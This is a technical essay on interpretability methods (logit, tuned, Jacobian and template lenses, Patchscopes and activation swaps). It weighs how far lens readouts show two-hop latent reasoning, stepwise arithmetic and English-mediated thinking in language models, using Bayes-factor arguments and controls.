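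For the capitals, an obvious common cause is the text that people and models learn from. "Chicago" appears near "Illinois" far more often than "Springfield" does, so the right answer may come slowly to people and emerge late in models even if the two mechanisms are very different. Researchers could reduce this effect by choosing questions where both cities appear with the state about equally often. If layerwise measures still predicted which questions people found difficult, the case for a deeper similarity would be stronger.

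Hu and colleagues suggest that similar properties of a question may make it easier or harder for both models and people, which is a narrower claim than that they share a process. It could be true even if people correct a first intuition and the models only add up evidence.

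## Intermediate answers as a sign of step-by-step reasoning

At least three explanations besides two-step reasoning fit readouts in which "spider" ranks high in the middle layers and "8" ranks first at the end.

The first is association. "Spins webs" might bring up "spider" as a by-product that isn't used to produce the answer. The second is a shortcut, in which the model links part of the question directly to the answer because the two often appear together in its training text. These two explanations usually go together, because a model that doesn't use "spider" must reach "8" some other way. The third is overlap. The direction in activation space that represents the intermediate answer may partly coincide with the direction for the final answer, as it might for "France" and "Paris". A lens could then show both words when the model has represented only one.

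### Two-hop questions

Researchers call questions like the spider example "two-hop questions". In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for hidden intermediate answers in three LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their 45,595 prompts included "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate answer is Stevie Wonder.

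They used the logit lens to score the first token of "Stevie Wonder" at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'", then scored the same token when the prompt named a different song, "Thriller". At the best layer, the score was higher with the matching prompt in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, where chance would give 50%.

Scoring the same name on two prompts rules out a fixed preference for common words but not association, because the title "Superstition" might bring up Stevie Wonder regardless of the rest of the prompt. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the song and changed the relation in another comparison, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The name still scored higher with "the singer of" in 63% to 76% of cases, so the song title alone does not explain the result.

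To test the second hop, they nudged the activation in the direction that most increased the Stevie Wonder score. This moved the model's output closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in 61% to 65% of cases, and larger models did no better. Even this intervention leaves the third explanation open. If the directions for Stevie Wonder and his mother's name overlap, the nudge could have promoted her name directly.

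Averages like these are weak evidence about any single prompt. Even if the first hop always raised the score, a rise would have a Bayes factor of at most 2, because the score would also rise on half of the prompts without the first hop. In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but the separate success rates of 71% and 64% would give 45% if the tests were independent, so the combined figure adds almost no evidence that the first hop feeds the second. The evidence was stronger for 12 of the 52 kinds of question, where the largest model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts.

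In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) compared questions that models answered correctly with questions they got wrong despite knowing both facts involved. One such question is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate answer is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. They first removed any question that a model could answer without the song title or without the words "the performer of", because the model might be using a shortcut.

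They used Patchscopes instead of a lens. This method inserts an activation into a new prompt and has the model describe it in words, so it can produce names that span several tokens, such as "John Lennon". The table shows how often Patchscopes found the intermediate answer at the last token of the first hop, which is "Imagine" in this example.

| Model | Found when the final answer was right | Found when the final answer was wrong |
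|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% |

The intermediate answer appeared at most 1.4 times as often when the model succeeded as when it failed, and in one model it appeared slightly more often in failures. Models can evidently reach the intermediate answer and then fail to use it. Decoding "John Lennon" is therefore poor evidence that the model completed the second step.

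The method may also find an intermediate answer too early. An inserted activation passes through further layers, so an activation that held only "the performer of Imagine" could become "John Lennon" after the insertion. A tuned lens can similarly show an answer that the model has not yet computed.

Biran and colleagues also found that the final answer usually appeared later than the intermediate one. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, John Lennon first appeared at layer 8 on average and Yoko Ono at layer 17. But they looked for Yoko Ono at the last token of the prompt, which has to collect information from "Imagine" through attention. A model that looked up Yoko Ono directly at "Imagine" and copied her name to the end could show the same delay.

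In their most informative test, they copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, which fits the idea that the first hop had finished too late for the remaining layers to complete the second. But an answer counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of the successes may be due to chance.

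Later studies disagree about how strictly the steps occur in order. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), logit-lens readouts show strong evidence for the intermediate answer by layer 5, and evidence for the final answer rises in later layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that Patchscopes could decode entities from different hops across the layers at the subject's position. It also finds that information about later hops can reach the last token early. The paper suggests that this early recall can bias the choice of answer without necessarily changing the reasoning.

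A model may form a clear intermediate answer and still be unable to use it. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tested transformers on combinations of facts unlike those in their training data. The models could not get from their internal state for the intermediate answer to the final answer, even though they had learned the second fact. Adding training examples that mapped each intermediate entity to itself fixed this by teaching the models to treat the internal state and the written name as the same thing.

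### Removing shortcuts from the questions

Suppose a question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year. A model may answer correctly just because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear in the same texts. It might also guess "United States" because that is a common answer to questions about countries. The same five researchers who had studied LLaMA-2 found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset allowed the first shortcut.

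Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore built a stricter test of 7,232 questions. They kept a question only if its subject and its answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. For each model, they also excluded questions the model could answer without the subject. They measured how often each of 41 models answered a two-hop question correctly when it could also answer correctly about each of the two facts separately.

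Accuracy depended heavily on the type of intermediate answer. GPT-4o answered 84.5% of questions correctly when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5.7% when it was a year. Its overall score was 7.6% because more than 95% of the questions had a year as the intermediate answer. It scored 92.8% when it could write out the steps. The models' average score was about three times as high on similar questions without the safeguards as on questions with them.

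That last comparison gives a rough prior. If models combine facts equally often in both sets, about a third of their correct answers to the unfiltered questions came from combining facts. Raising a prior of one third to 95% would require a Bayes factor of 38, far more than the early decoding results can provide. The prior would be much higher for a question whose intermediate answer is a country and much lower for one whose intermediate answer is a year.

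Yang and colleagues also applied Patchscopes to the small model Mistral 7B and found intermediate answers more often on the country questions than on the year questions. We would expect this difference if decoding tracked two-step reasoning, but because the comparison is between kinds of question, the difference could also come from anything that makes countries easier to decode than years.

For one model, OLMo 7B, researchers could search all of the training data in order. The model eventually answered 13 of 110 suitable two-hop questions correctly, and for 12 of them it had learned the separate facts first. The subject and the answer had never appeared together in training, so a direct association cannot explain these successes. Small models can therefore reason in two steps without writing out the steps, but they seldom do.

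More recent work on training suggests the prior should stay low for small models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that silent two-hop reasoning about birth years began to appear only in its largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. Even in those runs, most of the advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. The Jacobian lens experiments used much more capable models.

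### Swapping the intermediate answer

The Jacobian lens gives each token a direction in activation space. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used these directions to replace one concept with another. They measured how much of the activation h lay along the "spider" direction and how much along the "ant" direction, then exchanged the two amounts:

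h_new = h + (c_ant − c_spider) v_spider + (c_spider − c_ant) v_ant

Here v is a token's direction and c is the amount of it in the activation. If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edit removes 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant". Everything outside those two directions stays the same.

Applying this edit at every token position changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. The answer therefore depended on "spider", which was not just a by-product. The model was also not relying solely on a direct link from "spins webs" to "8", because the edit would have left that link intact. General disruption might have changed the "8", but it would not have favoured "6".

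The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top output in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If they tried each prompt once, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 40% to 67% for Haiku and 56% to 81% for the other two. The difference between the models could therefore be due to chance.

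The failures are hard to interpret. In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues made the same kind of swap in one-step questions that named a country, month, animal or number. Swapping "France" for "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded when the researchers doubled the edit's strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries but none of 48 worked for numbers.

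Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction. In those cases, the model may have been using a representation that the lens direction did not capture. A successful swap is therefore good evidence that the model uses the intermediate answer, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

One could also object that lens directions are special because the lens derives them from effects on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second representation of each intermediate answer without the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. Features specific to one question, such as the number of legs, should largely cancel out.

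The researchers split each of these averages into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 60% for the original lens directions. Swapping the remainder worked on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values. The lens directions therefore captured a small part of the representation that had most of the effect on the answer.

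### Comparing swaps at different layers

These results could still be due to overlap between the directions. In the parallel model, which adds "French" to "capital" without a lookup, replacing "France" with "Germany" also turned "Paris" into "Berlin". The replacement could have the same effect even if the directions were only similar.

Suppose that the directions for the two countries and the two capitals all have length one. Each country overlaps with its own capital by 0.4, and every other pair is perpendicular. Replacing one unit of "France" with "Germany" raises the score for "Berlin" relative to "Paris" by 0.8:

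(Germany − France) · (Berlin − Paris) = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8

Replacing one unit of "Paris" with "Berlin" raises it by 2. So if overlap were the whole explanation, editing the answer directly should work at least as well as editing the country at every layer. If the model looks up the capital, editing the country should work better before the lookup.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate answer took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the final answer. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda treats this as evidence against both the parallel model and the simpler idea that the directions for "France" and "Paris" happen to be similar.

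The layer comparison covers only the trials in which a swap succeeded, so it leaves out 30% of Sonnet's trials. In the successful trials, the combined results are much stronger evidence for two steps than the order of the readouts is. The swap shows that the answer depends on the intermediate concept, and its timing shows that it did not work by accidentally editing the answer itself.

### An arithmetic problem with two intermediate answers

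Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. A person would calculate 21, then 42, then 49. In the Jacobian lens readouts, all three numbers began to rise at about the same layer, but 21 first ranked top around layer 71 (on a scale from 0 to 100), 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers.

This sequence alone is not conclusive evidence of step-by-step reasoning. All three numbers are multiples of 7, which is in the prompt, so they could appear partly because the model associates 7 with its multiples. That explanation would make their order a coincidence, but we can't tell from one example how often such coincidences occur.

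The causal check used directions computed without the lens. For each intermediate answer, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over many prompts where it had some other value, then subtracted the average over prompts where it had its true value. They added the difference to the activation at one layer at a time. If the model calculates in steps, replacing 21 with 30 should move its answer towards 30 × 2 + 7 = 67, while replacing 42 with 30 should move it towards 30 + 7 = 37.

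Replacing 21 changed the answer as predicted around layer 71 but had no effect much earlier or later. Replacing 42 changed it as predicted around layer 79, and replacing 49 did so only in the last few layers. The model therefore used each number at about the depth where the lens showed it, which neither association nor a direct link from the prompt to 49 would predict. This agreement between two methods also supports the timing of the readouts.

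A further test on Sonnet 4.5 provides the clearest evidence against overlap. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model's top answer 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made it 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The effect of 63 therefore depended on which calculations remained. If 63 affected the answer only because its direction resembled that of some other number, it should have pushed the model towards the same number both times.

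The lens also showed the word "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. The model seems to have combined the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation. But swapping 4 or 17 along their lens directions had almost no effect, and swapping 7 had only a partial effect. The experiments show how the model used 21 after computing it, but not how it added 4 and 17, so they support describing only the later part of the calculation as "step-by-step".

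### The replication on Qwen

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to reproduce the results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They built a Jacobian lens from 25 prompts instead of a thousand. This should make little difference, since Gurnee and colleagues had found that ten prompts worked nearly as well. They also wrote new test questions because Qwen is less capable than the Claude models.

| Type of prompt | Result on Qwen |
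|---|---|
| Multilingual | Replicated, for both readouts and swaps |
| Typo | Replicated |
| Two-hop recall | Swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Poetry | Did not replicate |
| Arithmetic | Did not replicate |

In an example from the multilingual result, Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English word "big" before the Chinese answer, and changing "big" to "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". In the poetry result, replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" near the start of a line changed Claude's ending from "the coming fight" to "the morning light".

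The two-hop result most weakens the inference from a decoded intermediate to two-step reasoning, because the answer swap always worked better, as overlap would predict. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. Qwen could answer only fairly simple ones, including pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be related in a simple way. If so, Qwen might still reason in steps on harder questions, but the replication did not include any that could show this.

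This explanation is plausible, but Nanda proposed it after seeing the result. Researchers could test it by measuring each pair's overlap before comparing the swaps layer by layer. If Qwen looks up answers, the intermediate swap should have a larger effect than the answer swap at earlier layers for pairs with little overlap, such as "spider" and "8". An answer swap that includes the final layers is a poor comparison because it can change the output directly, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

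For poetry and arithmetic, Nanda suggests that the cause could be a mistake in the replication or Qwen's weaker abilities. The vocabulary might also matter in arithmetic, since a lens has no entry for 21 if the model splits numbers into digits.

These failures do not undermine the interventions on Claude, because those tested different models on different questions. But they mean that the best evidence for ordered steps comes from one company's models. Seeing "France" and then "Paris" in Qwen's readouts is much weaker evidence that Qwen reasoned in two steps.

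### Models trained to reason without words

Some researchers train models to reason without writing out their steps. Before answering, these latent reasoning models take a fixed number of extra steps, feeding their final-layer activation back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) examined Coconut and CODI, two methods for building such models, in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* They applied each method to GPT-2 Small and to a Llama model with about a billion parameters, using six latent steps in every case.

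Dilgren and Wiegreffe first tested whether the models needed the latent steps. On two sets of logic problems, the models nearly always gave the same answer when the researchers cut the steps short, and usually did so even when no steps were left. The researchers also trained models that could answer with or without latent steps, so that both modes had the same training. On the logic problems, these models' accuracy without the steps was within 0.4 percentage points of their accuracy with them.

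In earlier work, Coconut's developers decoded the latent steps on a logic task and found probability spread over several possible paths, which they interpreted as a search along many paths at once. The decoded words may accurately describe what the latent steps contain, but the models could reach the same answers without those steps, which undercuts the search interpretation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the models might still search when given all six steps, or while they read the prompt.

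Arithmetic word problems did require some of the latent steps. One problem is to find how long someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected solution is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for a correct solution among the ten highest-ranked tokens at each latent step, and required the numbers used in each calculation to appear before its result.

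| Solution searched for | Share of problems where they found it |
|---|---|
| Correct solution, when the model's answer was right | 65–93% |
| Correct solution, when the model's answer was wrong | 24–36% |
| Any of five solutions to other problems | 2–8% |

The ranges cover the four models. The search found a correct solution at least eight times as often as a solution to another problem, so it was not just producing false matches. But it found a correct solution only about two to four times as often when the model was right as when it was wrong. Neither ratio is the Bayes factor for step-by-step reasoning. Calculating that would require a set of problems that the models answered correctly without reasoning step by step.

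The solutions to other problems are also an easy comparison, because they mostly involve different numbers. A harder comparison would use solutions that combine the question's numbers incorrectly, for example by multiplying 10 minutes by the 8 sudokus. The high success rates also depended on letting the search take numbers from the question. Without this, it found complete solutions in 65% of correct cases for Coconut on GPT-2 but only 8–17% for the other three models, whose latent steps mostly contained results such as 30 and 40.

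A second test changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. If the 3 crosswords became 4, for example, 30 should become 40. For Coconut on GPT-2, every step of a decoded solution passed all three such checks in 67% of correct cases, and at least one check in 93%. The match between the decoded numbers and the calculation is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence. But a mere by-product of the calculation would also change with the inputs, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe say they have not shown that the models use the decoded solutions.

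The prior probability of step-by-step reasoning was also unusually high, because both methods train a model on written solutions. Coconut replaces one written step with a latent one at each stage of training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that their decoding may have succeeded because of this training, and that it could fail on models that learn to reason silently without written solutions.

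## The same readout under different processes, and missing readouts

A lens can show the same word in two runs of a model even though the answer depends on that word in only one of them. Two experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) show how well a readout separates such cases. Both give Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same passage with different tasks, so the researchers know which task the model is doing without consulting the lens.

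### "Spanish" in four tasks

The first experiment used eight short passages, each in a language that the text never names. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The researchers then exchanged the passage's language for another one along the Jacobian lens directions, at the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" had these effects:

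| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the swap changed the answer on almost every trial when the model had to name the language or reason from it. The swap left the model's continuations and its detection of a foreign sentence largely unchanged. Yet the language's name appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all four tasks.

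Suppose someone takes "Spanish" in the readout as a signature that the model is using the language's name in flexible reasoning, meaning that it applies whatever operation the question asks for. If the word appeared for all eight passages in every task (an illustrative figure), the Bayes factor would be

P("Spanish" | flexible reasoning) / P("Spanish" | continuation) = 1 / 1 = 1

The readout would then leave the prior unchanged. With a sample of only eight passages, eight out of eight is compatible with a true rate as low as 63%, but even a likelihood ratio of 1/0.63, or about 1.6, would be weak evidence.

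The swap is much more informative. Suppose it changed the answer for all eight passages in one task and for none in another. Adding half a success and half a failure to each count, to allow for the small samples, gives rates of 94% and 6%, a ratio of 17. However, the researchers edited only the question, so the model could still have taken the language from the passage when it continued the text. The result shows that continuation did not depend on "Spanish" at the edited tokens, but not that it never uses that direction.

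Gurnee and colleagues call continuation and anomaly detection "automatic", and suggest that one could define automatic processing as whatever does not depend on the lens directions. The link between those directions and flexible reasoning would then be true by definition. When the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, sparing those for words the model was about to say, translation suffered badly but scores on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU stayed near normal. The definition would therefore class answering exam questions as automatic, which few people would accept.

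### Line length without numbers

The second experiment used eleven passages divided into lines. A model needs some information about line length to continue such a passage with line breaks in the right places. The researchers also asked the model directly for the length of a line, or for the first letter of the word for that number.

In one passage, the model wrapped its lines at about the right width while no numbers appeared in the readouts. When asked for the length, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 token positions. When asked for the first letter, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never output one. Swapping the numbers in the forties for those in the sixties changed "46" to "65" and "F" to "S", but did not move the line breaks. The other passages followed the same pattern, with numbers almost absent during line wrapping.

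Here the readout does differ between tasks. If numbers appeared for none of the eleven passages during line wrapping, the true rate could still be as high as 28%. With a rate near 100% when the question requires the count, the Bayes factor for explicit use of the count would be at least about 3.5, and probably much higher.

The absence of numbers does not show that the model lacked the information or failed to use it. The model performed the line-wrapping task correctly on nearly every trial, and it might have represented the length in a form that no number word closely matches, such as a graded estimate of how full the line was. Someone who looked only at the readouts for continuation could easily have concluded that the model doesn't track line length.

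### When a missing word counts as evidence

The Bayes factor for a missing readout compares how often the word is absent when the process occurs with how often it is absent when the process does not:

P(no Z | X) / P(no Z | not X) = (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

A value below 1 is evidence against the process. The next table assumes a false-alarm rate of 5% and shows the probability of the process when the lens does not show the word.

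| Hit rate | Bayes factor for a missing readout | Posterior from a prior of 50% | Posterior from a prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 34% | 83% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 17% | 65% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% | 32% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1% | 9% |

A missing readout would lower a prior of 90% to 5% only if the lens had a hit rate above 99.4%. No published test of a lens comes close to establishing such a rate for any type of reasoning.

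The hit rate also has to come from the task being studied. Suppose the lens shows a number for 90% of passages when someone asks for the line length. Applying that rate to a missing readout during line wrapping would lower the probability that the model tracks length from 90% to 49%. But the hit rate during line wrapping is close to zero, so the probability should stay at about 90%.

A second mental task can also lower the hit rate. When Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence while working out 3² − 2, the answer reached the top five in at least one readout on 95% of trials. When it also had to concentrate on citrus fruits, the rate fell to 72%. If the model worked out the answer every time and the lens produced no false alarms, the Bayes factor for a missing answer would be 0.05 in the first case and 0.28 in the second.

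Searching more layers helps only if the lens misses a concept for different reasons at different layers. If each of 25 layers independently had a 10% chance of showing the concept, the lens would miss it at every layer only 7% of the time. But if the vocabulary has no token for the concept, the lens will miss it at all 25 layers.

### Concepts that take several tokens

Gurnee and colleagues measured this vocabulary problem with a second method, the template lens, which can read whole words. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, and averaged the model's activations just before the word would appear. The direction for the word is

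template = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_word − μ)

Here μ_word is the average for that word, μ is the average for the other words, and Σ describes how activations vary across all the passages. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable.

They then tested both lenses on 126 multi-step questions whose intermediate answers ranged from one token to four. The Jacobian lens was good at finding single-token answers but did much worse as the answers grew longer, while the template lens performed about equally well at every length. On a question that required thinking of photosynthesis, the Jacobian lens showed only the fragment "phot".

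The missing words affected the model's answers. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the first tokens of the two names did not have this effect. Someone who tested only those tokens might have concluded that the model answered without representing the composer.

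The template lens is not a complete substitute. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the answer. Its final-layer readouts also had the model's actual next word in the top ten only 67% of the time.

### Information outside the lens directions

A property can also be missing from the readouts when its name is an ordinary token. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model predicted "unacceptable", but "adjective" was absent from the readouts. When they instead asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions. They found similar results for verb tense, British spelling and several other properties. The model's prediction fit the property in every case, so the model was using information whose name was missing from the lens readouts.

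A related experiment compared the lens with probes for properties such as verb tense and programming language. The researchers removed each probe's overlap with the lens directions, so that the probe measured only information outside those directions. They then either showed the model text that had the property or told it to imagine that other text had it.

A sentence actually in the past tense raised the tense probe's score by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's list. Telling the model to imagine a property raised the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations but moved the probe by about one at most. An instruction to imagine Python could therefore make "python" appear in the readouts for a piece of JavaScript without changing the model's other information about the code. The absence of "past" is thus only weak evidence that a text is not in the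 past tense, and the word's presence may reflect only what the prompt asked the model to imagine.

Word lists show both kinds of error. When the model read 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the top 25 across all the middle and late layers, and usually just one or two appeared at a single layer. The others were still available, because attention can retrieve information from earlier positions, so a word's absence from the readout was almost no evidence that the model hadn't read it. When the 80 words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared in the readout after the model had read the first few. These included words it had not yet reached, so seeing a word in the readout was almost no evidence that the model had read it.

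AI agents already use lens readouts to audit models, so the risk is practical. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. An auditing agent had to judge whether the model had represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka". It found no Russian-specific words in the Jacobian lens readouts at those positions and answered no. The official answer was yes, but it came from a natural-language autoencoder, which can invent details. The lens may have missed the information, or the autoencoder may have made it up. The agent also read only one layer, and the absence of Russian words from the top 25 there did not justify concluding that the model had no such representation.

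### Do models think in English?

Since 2024, researchers have debated a claim based largely on lens readouts. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama-2, a family of models trained on text that was about 90% English. When one prompt required translating the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers showed the English "flower", and the Chinese word replaced it only near the end. The same sequence appeared on average across 353 translation prompts and in all three model sizes.

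They deliberately avoided the tuned lens, which could have skipped to the Chinese answer and hidden the very effect they were looking for.

Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers hold concepts that aren't specific to any language, and that English words happen to lie closest to those concepts. They preferred this to the popular reading, in which the model translates its input into English, thinks in English and translates back. This was partly because middle-layer activations pointed mostly in directions that are unrelated to any output word, which the logit lens can't decode. By their measure, activations in the largest model were only about 20% as aligned with the vocabulary as a typical word is, rising to 30% in the last ten layers.

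A small calculation shows why the readouts fit both explanations. Let "concept", "English" and "Chinese" be perpendicular vectors of length one, and suppose the two words for a flower have these directions:

English word = 0.9 concept + 0.44 English

Chinese word = 0.6 concept + 0.8 Chinese

If the middle-layer activation is just the concept, the English word scores 0.9 and the Chinese word 0.6, so English ranks first even though the activation contains nothing English. If the activation is the concept plus English, the scores are 1.34 and 0.6, and the ranking is the same. Adding one unit of Chinese to the bare concept raises the Chinese word's score to 1.4 and puts it first, as in the last layers of Llama-2. A readout that shows English first and then Chinese is therefore about as likely if the model thinks in English as if it uses shared concepts with English labels (a Bayes factor near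 1).

### How scores can favour English

Nanda also suggests, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, that English tokens may have slightly longer vectors in the unembedding matrix, perhaps because they are more common. Longer vectors make scores more variable, and a list of the top few words selects for extreme scores. Suppose the scores of Chinese and English tokens follow bell curves that both have a mean of 0, but with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 respectively. A score above 3 is then 4.6 times as likely for an English token. Nanda still thinks the evidence as a whole suggests that English is the more natural representation for Claude.

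The choice of decoder also affects the readout. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared three ways of identifying the language of the same activations: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a method that fits a cluster to each language's activations and finds which cluster a new activation most resembles. On non-English exam questions, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the other two methods did, and those two favoured the language of the task.

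None of the three settles the question. The tuned lens may just be predicting the output language, and an activation can resemble other French activations because it encodes that the text is French, even if it encodes the concept in an English form. Bayazit and colleagues therefore treat the disagreement as a sign that the methods measure different things. They also found that in translation tasks without English, Llama-2 gave English words considerable probability, the more multilingual Aya-23 gave them less, and Apertus gave them less still. A quirk of the logit lens alone does not easily explain this difference between models.

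The absence of English words from a readout does not settle whether a model has an English-like intermediate state, either. *Getting More from Less* (2024) found no English outputs in the middle layers of Qwen1.5 with the logit lens, and noted that words sharing their first token with an English word could cause errors. Nanda reproduced the multilingual result in the later Qwen 3.6 27B with the Jacobian lens, using the Chinese words for the same concepts as a baseline. Because the two findings used different models and lenses, the first does not show that Qwen models in general lack such a state.

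### What interventions add

When Claude was asked for the opposite of "small" in Chinese, swapping the English "big" for "long" along the lens directions changed its answer to the Chinese word for "long", so directions with English labels affected a Chinese answer.

But the swap does not show that anything English about those directions mattered. If each direction is a concept plus a shared English part, the English parts cancel:

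(long + English) − (big + English) = long − big

The edit would change only the concept, as the shared-concept explanation requires. The word "Chinese" also appeared in the readouts, which suggests that the model kept the output language separate from the concept it was going to express.

Some internal features in Gurnee and colleagues' paper are consistent with this account. One responds to directions whose top words include "water" in English, Portuguese, French and Russian, along with common French words such as "avec", and then promotes "eau", the French for "water". It appears to combine a multilingual concept with a French context, but the paper describes only three such features.

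In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the strongest case for English as the medium. They generated sentences in four other languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit-lens readouts. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while words such as "the" and "of" seldom did, at least in the Llama and Aya models.

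Schut and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards a topic by adding a vector computed from sentences about it. Vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language. They argue that if the concept space were truly universal, vectors from all the languages would work about equally well.

That counts against a perfectly neutral space, but not against shared concepts that lie closer to English. The models have seen far more English, so English sentences may also give a less noisy estimate of a shared concept. In the same study, vectors for one concept in different languages were fairly similar. Blending the activations for a fact in two languages mostly preserved the correct answer and changed only its language. We would expect both results if concept and language were largely separate. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) also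 describes work from 2025 that manipulated concept and language independently, and other work that found shared representations largely regardless of the mix of languages in training.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) separated language from content more directly. They found sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the activation at the end of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied an activation from a different sentence. The main model was the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B.

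When the successful prompt asked for English, copying its activation at layer 16 switched most outputs to English. Compared with the model's unedited output, overlap with a correct English translation improved by 8.0 points when the activation was copied at layer 15 and by 28.5 points at layer 16. Activations from a different sentence gave gains of 7.8 and 28.5 points, so the signal carried no detectable information about the sentence itself. Content began to transfer at layer 17. On a reading test, copying the activation for the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while an activation from another question gave about 26%, roughly chance.

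Those prompts asked for English, so the result at layer 16 could reflect the requested language rather than a default. But other target languages did not settle until about layer 24, which is evidence for a default. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in a Qwen and a Llama model.

Copying the English signal changed the output, so the signal is more than an artifact of scoring words. It can also be separated from the content, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the model first translates a sentence into English and then reasons from the translation. On present evidence, shared concepts with a bias towards English explain more of the results, and the size of the bias depends on the model. It is still unclear whether the model works in English between layers 17 and 24, because content and the English default are both present there and might depend on each other. One test would be to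 remove the English signal from those layers while leaving the concept in place. If the model does work in English there, its answers in Chinese should become less accurate.

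## Controls for claims about reasoning types

A researcher claiming that a model reasons in two steps has to rule out several kinds of error. Some of these can't be fixed after collecting the readouts, so the researcher has to guard against them beforehand.

1. Define the process and its rivals without referring to the lens. Otherwise the readout can become part of the definition, which makes the claim true automatically.
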